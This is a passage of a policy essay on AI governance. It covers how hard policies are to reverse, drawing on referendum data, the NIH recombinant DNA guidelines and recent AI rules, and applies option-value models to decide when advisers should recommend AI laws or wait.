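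The two claims are also compatible. The controls may have left Chinese developers short of computing power for several years and given China a stronger chip industry afterwards. Judged by the American government's own goals, the benefits come before the harms, so whether the controls were a good policy depends on when AI matters most for military power. Someone who expects decisive systems before 2030 will probably favour the controls, while someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread over decades should worry more about the industry that the controls may have helped to build.

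A ban on chip exports to China raises demand for Chinese chips, but a ban on chipmaking equipment makes those chips harder to produce. Advisers who treat "the export controls" as one policy can miss that the two bans may have opposite effects on China's chip industry.

More study in 2022 could have identified these effects but not their size, which depended on how Huawei, Nvidia and the Chinese government would respond. The partial reopening of sales offers a rough test. If Chinese firms return to Nvidia and Huawei's orders fall, the controls probably caused much of the switch to Huawei. If they stay with Huawei, the result will be ambiguous, because they might have switched anyway or the controls might have changed the market permanently.

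## How hard a policy is to undo

The American government could lift its chip export controls in a day, but doing so would not bring back the customers that the controls may have sent to Huawei. An adviser therefore needs to know how long a mistaken policy is likely to last and how much of its harm would remain after it ends. Researchers have measured how long policies last, though mainly for American state referendums.

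### What close votes reveal

Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, so a law's long life doesn't show that passing it made a difference. Voters might have adopted the same policy a few years later anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, got around this problem by following more than 800 state policies that voters have narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

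He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.4% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.6%, and bad weather in one county might have switched the results. If narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to be in force decades later, passage itself is almost certainly the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because it looks for a jump in the outcome at the threshold.

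Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap shrank over time mainly because campaigners for the failed policies tried again and won, usually within a few decades. Repeal contributed less, since only about one in five of the policies that narrowly passed were gone after a century.

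Charities that fund policy campaigns had often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times as long. He also estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, if the campaigners would not have tried again after losing. This second estimate relies on the strong assumption that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones, but it probably better fits an adviser proposing an idea that nobody else is pursuing.

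His results need some adjustment before anyone applies them to technology law. His samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad show a similar pattern, but they are smaller and end earlier. He found that policies that attract a lot of public interest persist less, and saw some signs of the same for policies that legislators can easily adjust up or down, such as taxes. Rules for AI fit both descriptions, so they will probably persist less than the average policy in his data. He also counted a policy as in place if some version of it was, so a law that legislators had cut in half would still have counted, as would the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software after members narrowed them in 2017.

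Even policies that one person can cancel tend to survive. Freitas-Groff mentions a paper on presidential executive orders that found an even lower repeal rate than he did, though it could not show whether a later president would have issued the same orders anyway.

### Why policies stay in place

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation for why laws persist is that people stop paying attention. Interest in a subject is unusually high around a vote and then returns to normal, after which nobody who could change the law is thinking about it. Suppose that in any year the repeal of a bad law has a 10% chance of reaching the legislature's agenda, and a 50% chance of passing if it does. The law will last 20 years on average, even if the repeal process is quick. A sunset clause helps mainly by putting the subject back on the agenda.

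Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies generally build their own support over time or that people change their minds in response to them. This casts doubt on a more familiar explanation for why policies are hard to undo, which is that a policy creates groups that benefit from it and will defend it. That explanation may hold only where the benefits go to a few well-organised groups. The American biofuel mandate seems to fit, since corn growers and ethanol producers have an obvious reason to lobby for it.

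Veto points, where somebody can stop a change, also keep policies in place. If 41 governments must all agree to a correction, and each is 98% likely to agree independently of the others, the correction has a 44% chance of passing.

Businesses become less eager for repeal as they spend money on compliance. Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 million to prepare for and $1 million a year after that. Repeal would save the firm the whole amount before it starts preparing, but only $1 million a year once it has finished. By then, the firm may also prefer that new competitors face the same costs. Businesses therefore have the most reason to fight a rule shortly before they have to spend the money.

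Other jurisdictions may also copy a policy, and each would have to repeal its own copy. Some effects continue even after every copy is gone. For example, export-grade ciphers still endangered web users fifteen years after the United States relaxed its encryption controls.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

American rules on genetic engineering are a good example of a government loosening early restrictions as it learned more. Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists move genes from one species into the cells of another. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because nobody could rule out that a new gene would make a harmless bacterium cause disease. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions. The National Institutes of Health, the main American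 funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it ran or funded, which took effect on 23 June 1976 (NIH 1976).

*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's 1983 insider account, describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, while in a P4 laboratory scientists reached into airtight cabinets through glove ports. The guidelines also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive an escape, and they prohibited a few experiments altogether.

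Within a year these precautions looked excessive. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed in June 1977 that *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium used in most of the experiments, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH's advisory committee had begun drafting looser rules that spring. NIH published one draft in September 1977 and another in July 1978. It mailed the second to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. It issued the revised guidelines on 22 December 1978.

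The revision lowered many of the requirements and set up a procedure for further changes, which anyone could propose. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and an official made the final decision after the committee voted. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, records that in July 1981 NIH exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80% of all studies used.

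The guidelines were easy to relax partly because Congress never made them law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Some would have licensed laboratories or stopped the research pending a risk assessment, but none reached the floor of either house. If one had passed, NIH would probably have had to ask Congress for permission to relax its rules. The guidelines were also easier to relax because NIH paid for experiments to measure the risks and because scientists who had to follow the precautions sat on the advisory committee. Those scientists had an interest in the outcome, and in 1978 NIH expanded the committee to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with backgrounds in fields such as law, public health and the environment.

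Scientists did not get rid of the guidelines completely, even though the fears that led to them had faded within a few years. In 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee's original work was winding down by then, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, but it took on new work after a working group recommended in 1983 that it oversee early research on transferring genes into people. In 2018, NIH proposed removing some of the reporting requirements for that research.

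Local governments copied the NIH guidelines too. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory in 1977 and added a few restrictions. Several other cities and the states of New York and Maryland also passed laws on recombinant DNA research. Britain had written its own rules, and according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European scientific advisers compared them with the NIH guidelines in 1976 and left each country to choose. NIH could relax its own text every three months, but it had no power over what other governments had added.

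### Two executive policies on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set a reporting rule for the largest AI models and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done, so three days later Trump ordered a review of those actions. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in the same week as the order, continued under a new name.

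The AI Diffusion Rule was in effect in practice for an even shorter time, but it remained law for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. With some exceptions, it required licences to export advanced AI chips and the parameters of the most advanced models anywhere in the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its purpose as limiting adversaries' access to AI technology and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

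Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In February 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a second rule for review, which would have rescinded parts of the first, but withdrew the second rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face some risk for sales that ignored the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

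The Bureau formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model parameters and several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the same interim final rule added new controls, including a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders exported without a licence was more than twice as high. The two provisions restrict different things, so this doesn't make the new rule twice as strict, but the Bureau has clearly not restored the rules of 2024.

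### Two AI statutes

In May 2024, Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only postponed the law to 30 June 2026. A working group of lawmakers and state officials then tried to reach an agreement.

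Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original law never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change partly to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis. The new law, which applies from January 2027, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

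The European Union postponed some of its AI rules before they took effect. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply two years later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also tightened the act by adding new bans, including one on AI-generated sexual images of children.

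| Policy | Adopted | What changed | Time since adoption | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | Broadly relaxed, December 1978 | 30 months | Two drafts, a public hearing and the director's decision |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | Most common experiments exempted, July 1981 | 5 years | A committee vote and an official's decision |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | Under 15 months | A new president's signature |
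| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Enforcement dropped, May 2025 | 4 months | A press release |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Mostly rescinded, November 2026 | 22 months | A new rule |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Replaced, May 2026 | 24 months | A new law, after two sessions without agreement on one |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | August 2024 | Postponed, July 2026 | 24 months | An amending law |

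The legal form of a policy doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to undo. NIH's director could change the guidelines with a signature, but he took longer to relax them than Colorado's legislature took to replace a statute, partly because nobody at NIH tried to change them for most of the first year. The change took 19 months from the committee's first meeting on the revision, in May 1977. Colorado took two years, counting from when Polis signed the law and asked for changes. The EU took eight months from the Commission's proposal.

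All three AI rules that had a start date changed shortly before it. The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, the EU postponed its duties with six days left, and Colorado replaced its law with 47 days left. Compliance costs would lead businesses to object most just before a rule starts, and that may also be when legislators have to decide. But these cases are well known because the rules were changed, and other AI laws, such as California's SB 53, have started on time.

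The AI cases contradict the referendum study less than they appear to. Freitas-Groff would probably have counted the EU's duties as still in place, and arguably Colorado's law too, since a version of it survives. Colorado's experience suggests that opponents can quickly weaken a technology law, but it is weak evidence about whether they can get rid of one.

### When good policies fall

NIH relaxed its guidelines after experts had examined the danger, but none of the AI policies changed because anyone had measured its effects. The Colorado law, the EU's high-risk duties and the Diffusion Rule's main requirements had not yet applied to anyone, so they had no effects to measure. Executive Order 14110 had been in force for over a year, but Trump revoked it on his first day, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

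A government can undo a good policy as easily as a bad one. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes the replacement of Colorado's AI act as a repeal of significant portions of the original, which EPIC had supported. Because the original act never applied, neither EPIC nor the businesses that opposed it can check whether people in Colorado lost useful protection against discrimination or the state avoided a costly mistake.

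After the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, Jenner & Block noted that the concerns behind it were as pressing as before. The department returned to some of those concerns eighteen months later with new controls. In the meantime, Chinese companies could rent computing power that the original rule, if it was useful, might have kept from them. If the rule was harmful, dropping it gave exporters only partial and temporary relief.

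Supporters of a repealed rule need a new majority to bring it back, but the EU's postponed high-risk duties will start automatically unless legislators act again. A firm that sells recruitment software therefore still has reason to prepare. However, job applicants have to wait another sixteen months for the protection, and opponents have gained time to seek a further delay. Colorado's legislators postponed their law once and then replaced it.

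### Rating reversibility in advance

An adviser can estimate effective reversibility before recommending a policy by asking what a mistake would cost. Let *h* be the harm a mistaken policy does each year, *d* the number of years before people recognise the mistake, *t* the number of years they then need to change the policy, and *L* the harm that continues after the change. The total cost is roughly

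*h* × (*d* + *t*) + *L*.

Suppose a bad rule does $40 million of harm a year and its faults take a year to become clear. The mistake costs about $53 million if an agency can then drop the rule in four months, $120 million if a legislature needs two years to repeal it, and $840 million if the law drops out of public attention and stays for twenty more years after its faults are clear. These figures leave out harm that remains after repeal. If that harm comes to $500 million, the agency's mistake costs $553 million and the legislature's $620 million, so the choice between an agency rule and a statute makes relatively little difference.

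The best evidence for *t* is how long the same institutions took to make their last few comparable changes, including the attempts that failed. Counting veto points helps when there are few precedents. An adviser should also ask who would still care enough to seek a correction in five years, since a law that is easy to amend can last for decades if nobody tries. A rule that slightly discourages thousands of researchers is more likely to be forgotten than one that costs a few large companies a lot of money.

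To estimate *d*, the adviser has to ask who would notice the harm and whether they could prove it. The Falmouth experts could examine a bacterium that laboratories had used for years, but unsent bug reports leave no such evidence. To estimate *L*, the adviser can list what would remain if the government repealed the policy, such as copies in other countries' laws, weak code in old software, or a competitor's new factories.

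A policy can score very differently on these questions. For the NIH guidelines, *t* was moderate. *L* was small because a laboratory could start an experiment once NIH allowed it, although it could not recover the lost time. For chip export controls, *t* is probably a few months, since the Bureau can change them without a vote in Congress. An adviser who looked only at the legal procedure would rate them among the easiest AI policies to undo, but *L* could be very large.

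## When waiting is worth its cost

When a policy is hard to undo, an adviser has a reason to wait until she knows more. But waiting loses whatever good the policy would have done in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land found a way to weigh the benefit of waiting against that loss.

### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner who preserves a tract of wilderness can still build on it later, when she knows more about its value as wilderness, but if she builds now, she cannot undo it. Cost-benefit analysts often replace each uncertain future benefit with its average, which ignores this difference and makes building now look better than it is. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

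The *option value of waiting* is the gain from deferring a hard-to-undo choice until more is known. It depends on three conditions set out in an OECD discussion of cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Irreversibility alone does not rule out an action. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that it reduces the benefits of acting, but these may still exceed the costs.

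Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) applied the idea to legislation in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*. A legislature can't recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be useless, doesn't know a law's benefits in advance, and can usually postpone the decision.

### A law that may help or harm

Suppose a proposed law would matter for two periods of two years each. It has a 0.6 probability of doing good worth 10 in each period and a 0.4 probability of doing harm worth 10 in each. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the law is good or harmful.

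If the legislature adopts the law now and can never repeal it, the law is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 on average. If the legislature waits, it gets nothing in the first period and adopts the law in the second only if the law is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 2, even though adopting the law now would do more good than harm on average.

The net gain of 2 from waiting is the value of the information minus the loss from delay. A legislature that waited but learned nothing would adopt the law in the second period on the same odds as before, for an average value of 2. Missing the first period therefore loses 4 − 2 = 2, and the information adds 6 − 2 = 4. The 4 is Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value," which Fisher and Hanemann warn against confusing with the net gain from waiting. Free information never has negative value, but waiting for it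 is a mistake if the delay loses more than the information adds.

The value of waiting also depends on how long it takes to learn the answer. If it takes *t* periods, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (2 − *t*), or 12 − 6*t*. A two-month consultation that settled the question would make waiting worth 11.5, almost three times as much as adopting the law at once. If the answer takes longer than one and a third periods, or two years and eight months, the legislature should adopt the law now.

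### What changes the answer

The table adds one factor at a time to the original example and then combines three of them.

| Change to the example | Adopting now | Waiting | Waiting is better if | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | Always | Wait |
| Legislature repeals a bad law with probability *r* | 4 + 4*r* | 6 | *r* is below 0.5 | Act with reversible rules |
| Chance to legislate disappears with probability *w* | 4 | 6(1 − *w*) | *w* is below one third | Act early |
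| Nobody learns anything unless the legislature acts | 4 | 2 | Never | Act early, or run a trial |
| A bad law costs its advisers *L* in lost influence | 4 − 0.4*L* | 6 | Always | Wait |
| *r* = 0.5, *w* = 0.2, and advisers can lose *L* | 6 − 0.4*L* | 4.8 | *L* is above 3 | Depends on *L* |

Repeal prevents the 10 of harm that a bad law would do in the second period, so it adds 0.4 × 10 × *r* to the value of adopting now. If repeal is certain, adopting now is worth 8, which is clearly better than waiting. But this assumes that good laws survive. If opponents also repeal a good law with probability *q*, adopting now is worth 6*q* less. The short time span also makes early adoption look better than it often is. If the law would matter for ten periods, and the legislature repeals a bad law either after the first period or never, adopting now is worth 20 + 36*r* and waiting is worth 54. Adopting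 now is then better only if *r* is above about 94%. Few bad laws are that likely to be repealed, given how many narrowly approved state policies were still in force a century later.

A closing window strengthens the case for early action, because a legislature that has lost its chance to act can't use what it learned by waiting. How much it strengthens the case depends on *w*, the chance that the window closes if the law would do good. Bad news about a technology can reopen a window, as the AI break-ins of summer 2026 did in California, so *w* may be small in the cases where the law is needed. But *w* will be large if the technology's makers become powerful enough to block the law while the legislature waits.

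Waiting also loses its advantage if nothing can be learned without acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill to find out how much is there. They thought it was less common in environmental decisions. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants, for example, without anyone clearing the land. An adviser on AI law can ask security researchers how they read a definition, but she may not learn how companies will respond to a licensing scheme until a government tries one.

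A trial is often better than adopting the law everywhere or doing nothing. Suppose the legislature permanently applies the law to a tenth of the firms it would eventually cover, and this reveals whether the law is good. The trial is then worth 5.8, nearly as much as waiting would be if information arrived by itself. But if a trial of that size has only a 10% chance of revealing whether the law is good, it is worth about 2.6. The best trial would then cover three-quarters of the firms and be worth 4.25, hardly more than adopting the law everywhere.

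Research that may fail is worth less than the example suggests. If waiting has a chance *k* of settling the question, its value is 2 + 4*k*, which exceeds 4 only if *k* is above one half. Muehlhauser's account of years of strategic research with little clear progress suggests a low *k* for the largest questions about AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives another reason to think *k* may be low. The scientists and companies best placed to discover a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report what they believe. Disclosure rules might raise *k* while a government postpones stricter measures.

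The last factor, lost influence, counts against early advice. In the combined example, waiting is better once *L* exceeds 3, which is less than a third of the good the law would do in one period. But *L* should include only the good that the advisers' later advice would have done. Society loses almost nothing if officials stop listening to one institute and get the same advice from another, but *L* could be much larger than the direct harm of the law if they stop listening to everyone on the subject. Advisers can also lose influence by staying silent while others shape the debate, as klevanoff argued, and that loss would have to be subtracted from the value of waiting.

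### When the technology can't be undone

For Arrow and Fisher, the irreversible act was building on the land, so waiting meant not building yet. In technology policy, a law may be hard to repeal and the technology may be hard to withdraw. "Waiting" can therefore mean delaying a law until its effects are better understood, or holding back the technology until its dangers are.

Suppose the law in the example does good by preventing harm from a technology. If the legislature waits, a share *i* of the harm in the second period becomes unavoidable because the technology has already spread. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *i*), and adopting the law now is better once *i* exceeds one third. The formula is the same as for the closing window, but here waiting loses value because the law has less harm left to prevent, even if the legislature is willing to act.

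Option value favours early restraint most clearly when a government can lift the restraint but nobody can recall the technology. For example, a government that blocks the release of an open-weight model can allow it a year later, but it can't retrieve the copies once the model is released. If the model turns out to be safe, the delay means losing a year of its benefits. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes draft guidance to American regulators, according to which postponing a rule may be especially costly if the rule protects against irreversible harm.

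### Two economic models with different answers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would do damage in every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

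In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half of the sectors that use the new technology unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They find that if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, society should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years.

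If the growth advantage is 1.8 points, the first sectors should start sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60 years. Full adoption should be this slow because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because delaying loses only a small part of the very large gains that fast growth would eventually bring.

Private firms in this model would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Barring its use in the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen can therefore be better than no regulation. This result depends on the assumption that society learns while it waits. In the model, the technology also improves at the same rate when nobody uses it, although in reality sales pay for much of the improvement.

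*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning, using a two-period model in which wider use makes people more likely to discover that AI is harmful. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without using the technology outside a laboratory. Drug trials work partly this way, but a laboratory may not reveal how a social media algorithm changes people's behaviour, because some effects appear only when many people use it.

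The numbers from the law example also work here. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 in each period, and there is a 40% chance that it also does damage worth 20. If people can learn by waiting, assume that they know the truth by the second period. If only use can reveal damage, the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The best policy in the first period is then:

| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn later | AI can't be withdrawn later |
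|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Adopt everywhere (worth 8) | Don't adopt yet (worth 6) |
| Only by using it | Adopt everywhere (worth 8) | Adopt in three-quarters of the economy (worth 4.25) |

Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay because they assume that people learn by waiting and often can't reverse adoption. If people learn only by using a technology, even a pessimist may want some early adoption. For example, if AI had a 52% chance of causing damage, it would do slightly more harm than good on average. A planner who could learn nothing would reject it, but one who could learn from use should adopt it in about 46% of the economy, even if she could never reverse that choice.

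Neither assumption about learning fits AI perfectly. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, but they did harm outside the laboratory. Developers also had to build the models before anyone could test them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a compromise in which a regulator decides whether a system needs a controlled trial, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it.

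Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. They recommend a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, when the regulator knows neither what the company has privately learned nor how far it discounts harm to others. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap has usually seen a reason for caution, and society has at least as much reason to be cautious. However, the model has only one company, and competition was a major reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

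Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They call it premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before the break-ins became public. In any case, the fact that the feared harm had not yet happened does not show that the advice lacked analysis.

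### What the models can't supply

The recommendation in the law example depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If *p* is the probability that the law is good, adopting it now is worth 40*p* − 20 and waiting is worth 10*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is below two thirds. An adviser should therefore wait if her estimate is 60% and act if it is 70%, but for a new technology, nobody could distinguish between those estimates using the available studies. Her estimate is also likely to be too high if she chose this law because it looked best among several.

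More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's main scenario, safety research needs at least 17.2 months to reduce the risk enough, and the regulator can allow 30. If the research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so Gan based the figure on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

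Acemoglu and Lensman are equally open about their inputs. They set the chance of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They stress that the few numbers that determine the best path are very uncertain.

A model also leaves out any outcome that its author hasn't thought of, and the omission can favour either adopting now or waiting. Suppose the model missed a 5% chance that the law does harm worth 50 in each period, and the other two outcomes keep their relative odds. Adopting now is then worth −1.2, while waiting is still worth 5.7. If the model instead missed a 5% chance that the law prevents a disaster worth 50 in each period, adopting now is worth 8.8 and waiting 8.2.

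After a brief study, the model tends to favour acting, because an adviser who has never considered how a law could backfire will put *p* close to 1. The model then gives further study a value of almost zero, as it would have for the intrusion-software controls in 2013.

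## Whether bad advice makes policymakers stop listening

In the last section's combined example, the choice between recommending the law now and waiting depended on *L*, the influence advisers would lose if the law turned out badly. Nobody has measured *L*. People who think *L* is large, as Flynn did in 2017, can mean several different things.

Officials may discount the adviser who made a bad proposal. They may also discount everyone else who works on the subject, which is poisoning the well in the strict sense. But a proposal can hurt later ones even if nobody's reputation suffers. Its opponents may organise to defeat it and still be organised when a better proposal comes along. Or one political party may become associated with the issue, giving the other a reason to reject anything connected with it.

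### Reputations in a new field

80,000 Hours argues that one person's mistakes harm others most in young fields without an expert consensus, because outsiders judge the problem by the people who work on it. It gives the example of a would-be founder who approaches every millionaire who might fund her before thinking through the objections. They turn her down and are less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan. Such mistakes do less damage in global health because the field is large and most people accept that it matters.

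The main real case 80,000 Hours gives is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was earning money in order to give it away. After prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2022, the causes he had supported lost standing too. The case shows that blame can spread from a person to the causes he supports, but fraud on that scale is a poor guide to what happens when a think tank picks the wrong threshold. 80,000 Hours itself warns against giving reputation too much weight.

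Anton Leicht, who worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, has argued that AI safety advocates damaged their own standing. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he describes how this happened with warnings that AI could help people make pathogens. Advocates usually hedged these warnings, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the biological risk from current models was limited, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.

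Leicht doesn't name any of these decision-makers or say how many there were. The warnings may also have been early rather than wrong. Five months after his article, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer argue that the biological risk from its models was low. An official who had stopped listening in 2024 would have done so shortly before that risk became harder to rule out.

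Some officials discount advice because of who paid for it. In September 2025, Leicht reported in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior members of the Trump administration were watching where AI safety groups got their money, and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's major funders. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had publicly linked that bill to a major funder too. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* stressed that the Center for AI Safety, which helped write the bill, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. More careful analysis would not protect advisers from this criticism, because it concerns their funding rather than the quality of their advice.

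Advisers can also lose credibility by changing their arguments to suit the political moment. After the 2024 election, many AI policy groups began to present their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht argues in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that officials see through this, and that a group they had considered neutral and expert then looks like another political player.

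### One senator's two bills

California provides the best test of the claim, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried to pass AI safety legislation twice in two years. SB 1047 would have made companies run safety tests on the most expensive models (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*) and created a state board to oversee those models. Academics and open-source developers objected, as did large companies. Wiener admitted, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is" (Reason, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*). Leicht writes that the critics mostly kept opposing the bill even after substantive concessions.

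The veto message suggests that Governor Newsom was still listening to advice. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. On the same day, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, he announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, would help develop "workable guardrails".

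SB 53, the narrower disclosure law that Newsom signed a year later, has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, so it also misses small, dangerous models. Newsom may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable for disclosure but not for heavier duties, or he may have cared less about this objection than he implied in his veto message.

The bill's sponsors may have lost some influence. A lead writer of the experts' report had also led the September 2024 statement that demanded strong evidence, so Newsom was taking advice from a different camp. However, this is weak evidence of lost influence, because no governor would ask the sponsors of a bill he had just vetoed to review the subject. One of those sponsors, the youth group Encode, evidently kept its reputation with Leicht, who a year later called it a great example of an effective organisation.

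It is harder to say whether SB 1047 helped SB 53. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release issued on the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. The sequence of events is better evidence, since the sponsors would have made that claim in any case, whereas the veto did lead to the report and the report to the new bill. But if Newsom would have signed a disclosure law in 2024, starting with SB 1047 delayed such a law by a year. If he would have vetoed that law too, or legislators would have ignored it, SB 1047 caused no delay and probably prompted the report.

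California's experience with SB 1047 is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that one badly received proposal closes the subject for years. In February 2025, Leicht warned advocates in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* against preparing for another fight like the one over that bill. Wiener returned to the legislature that year with a weaker bill and won.

SB 1047 is also an imperfect test because nobody has shown that it was bad advice. Its cost threshold would have become outdated, but Newsom himself took up two of its main ideas in 2026. The case mostly shows what happened after a disputed proposal lost.

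### The organised opposition

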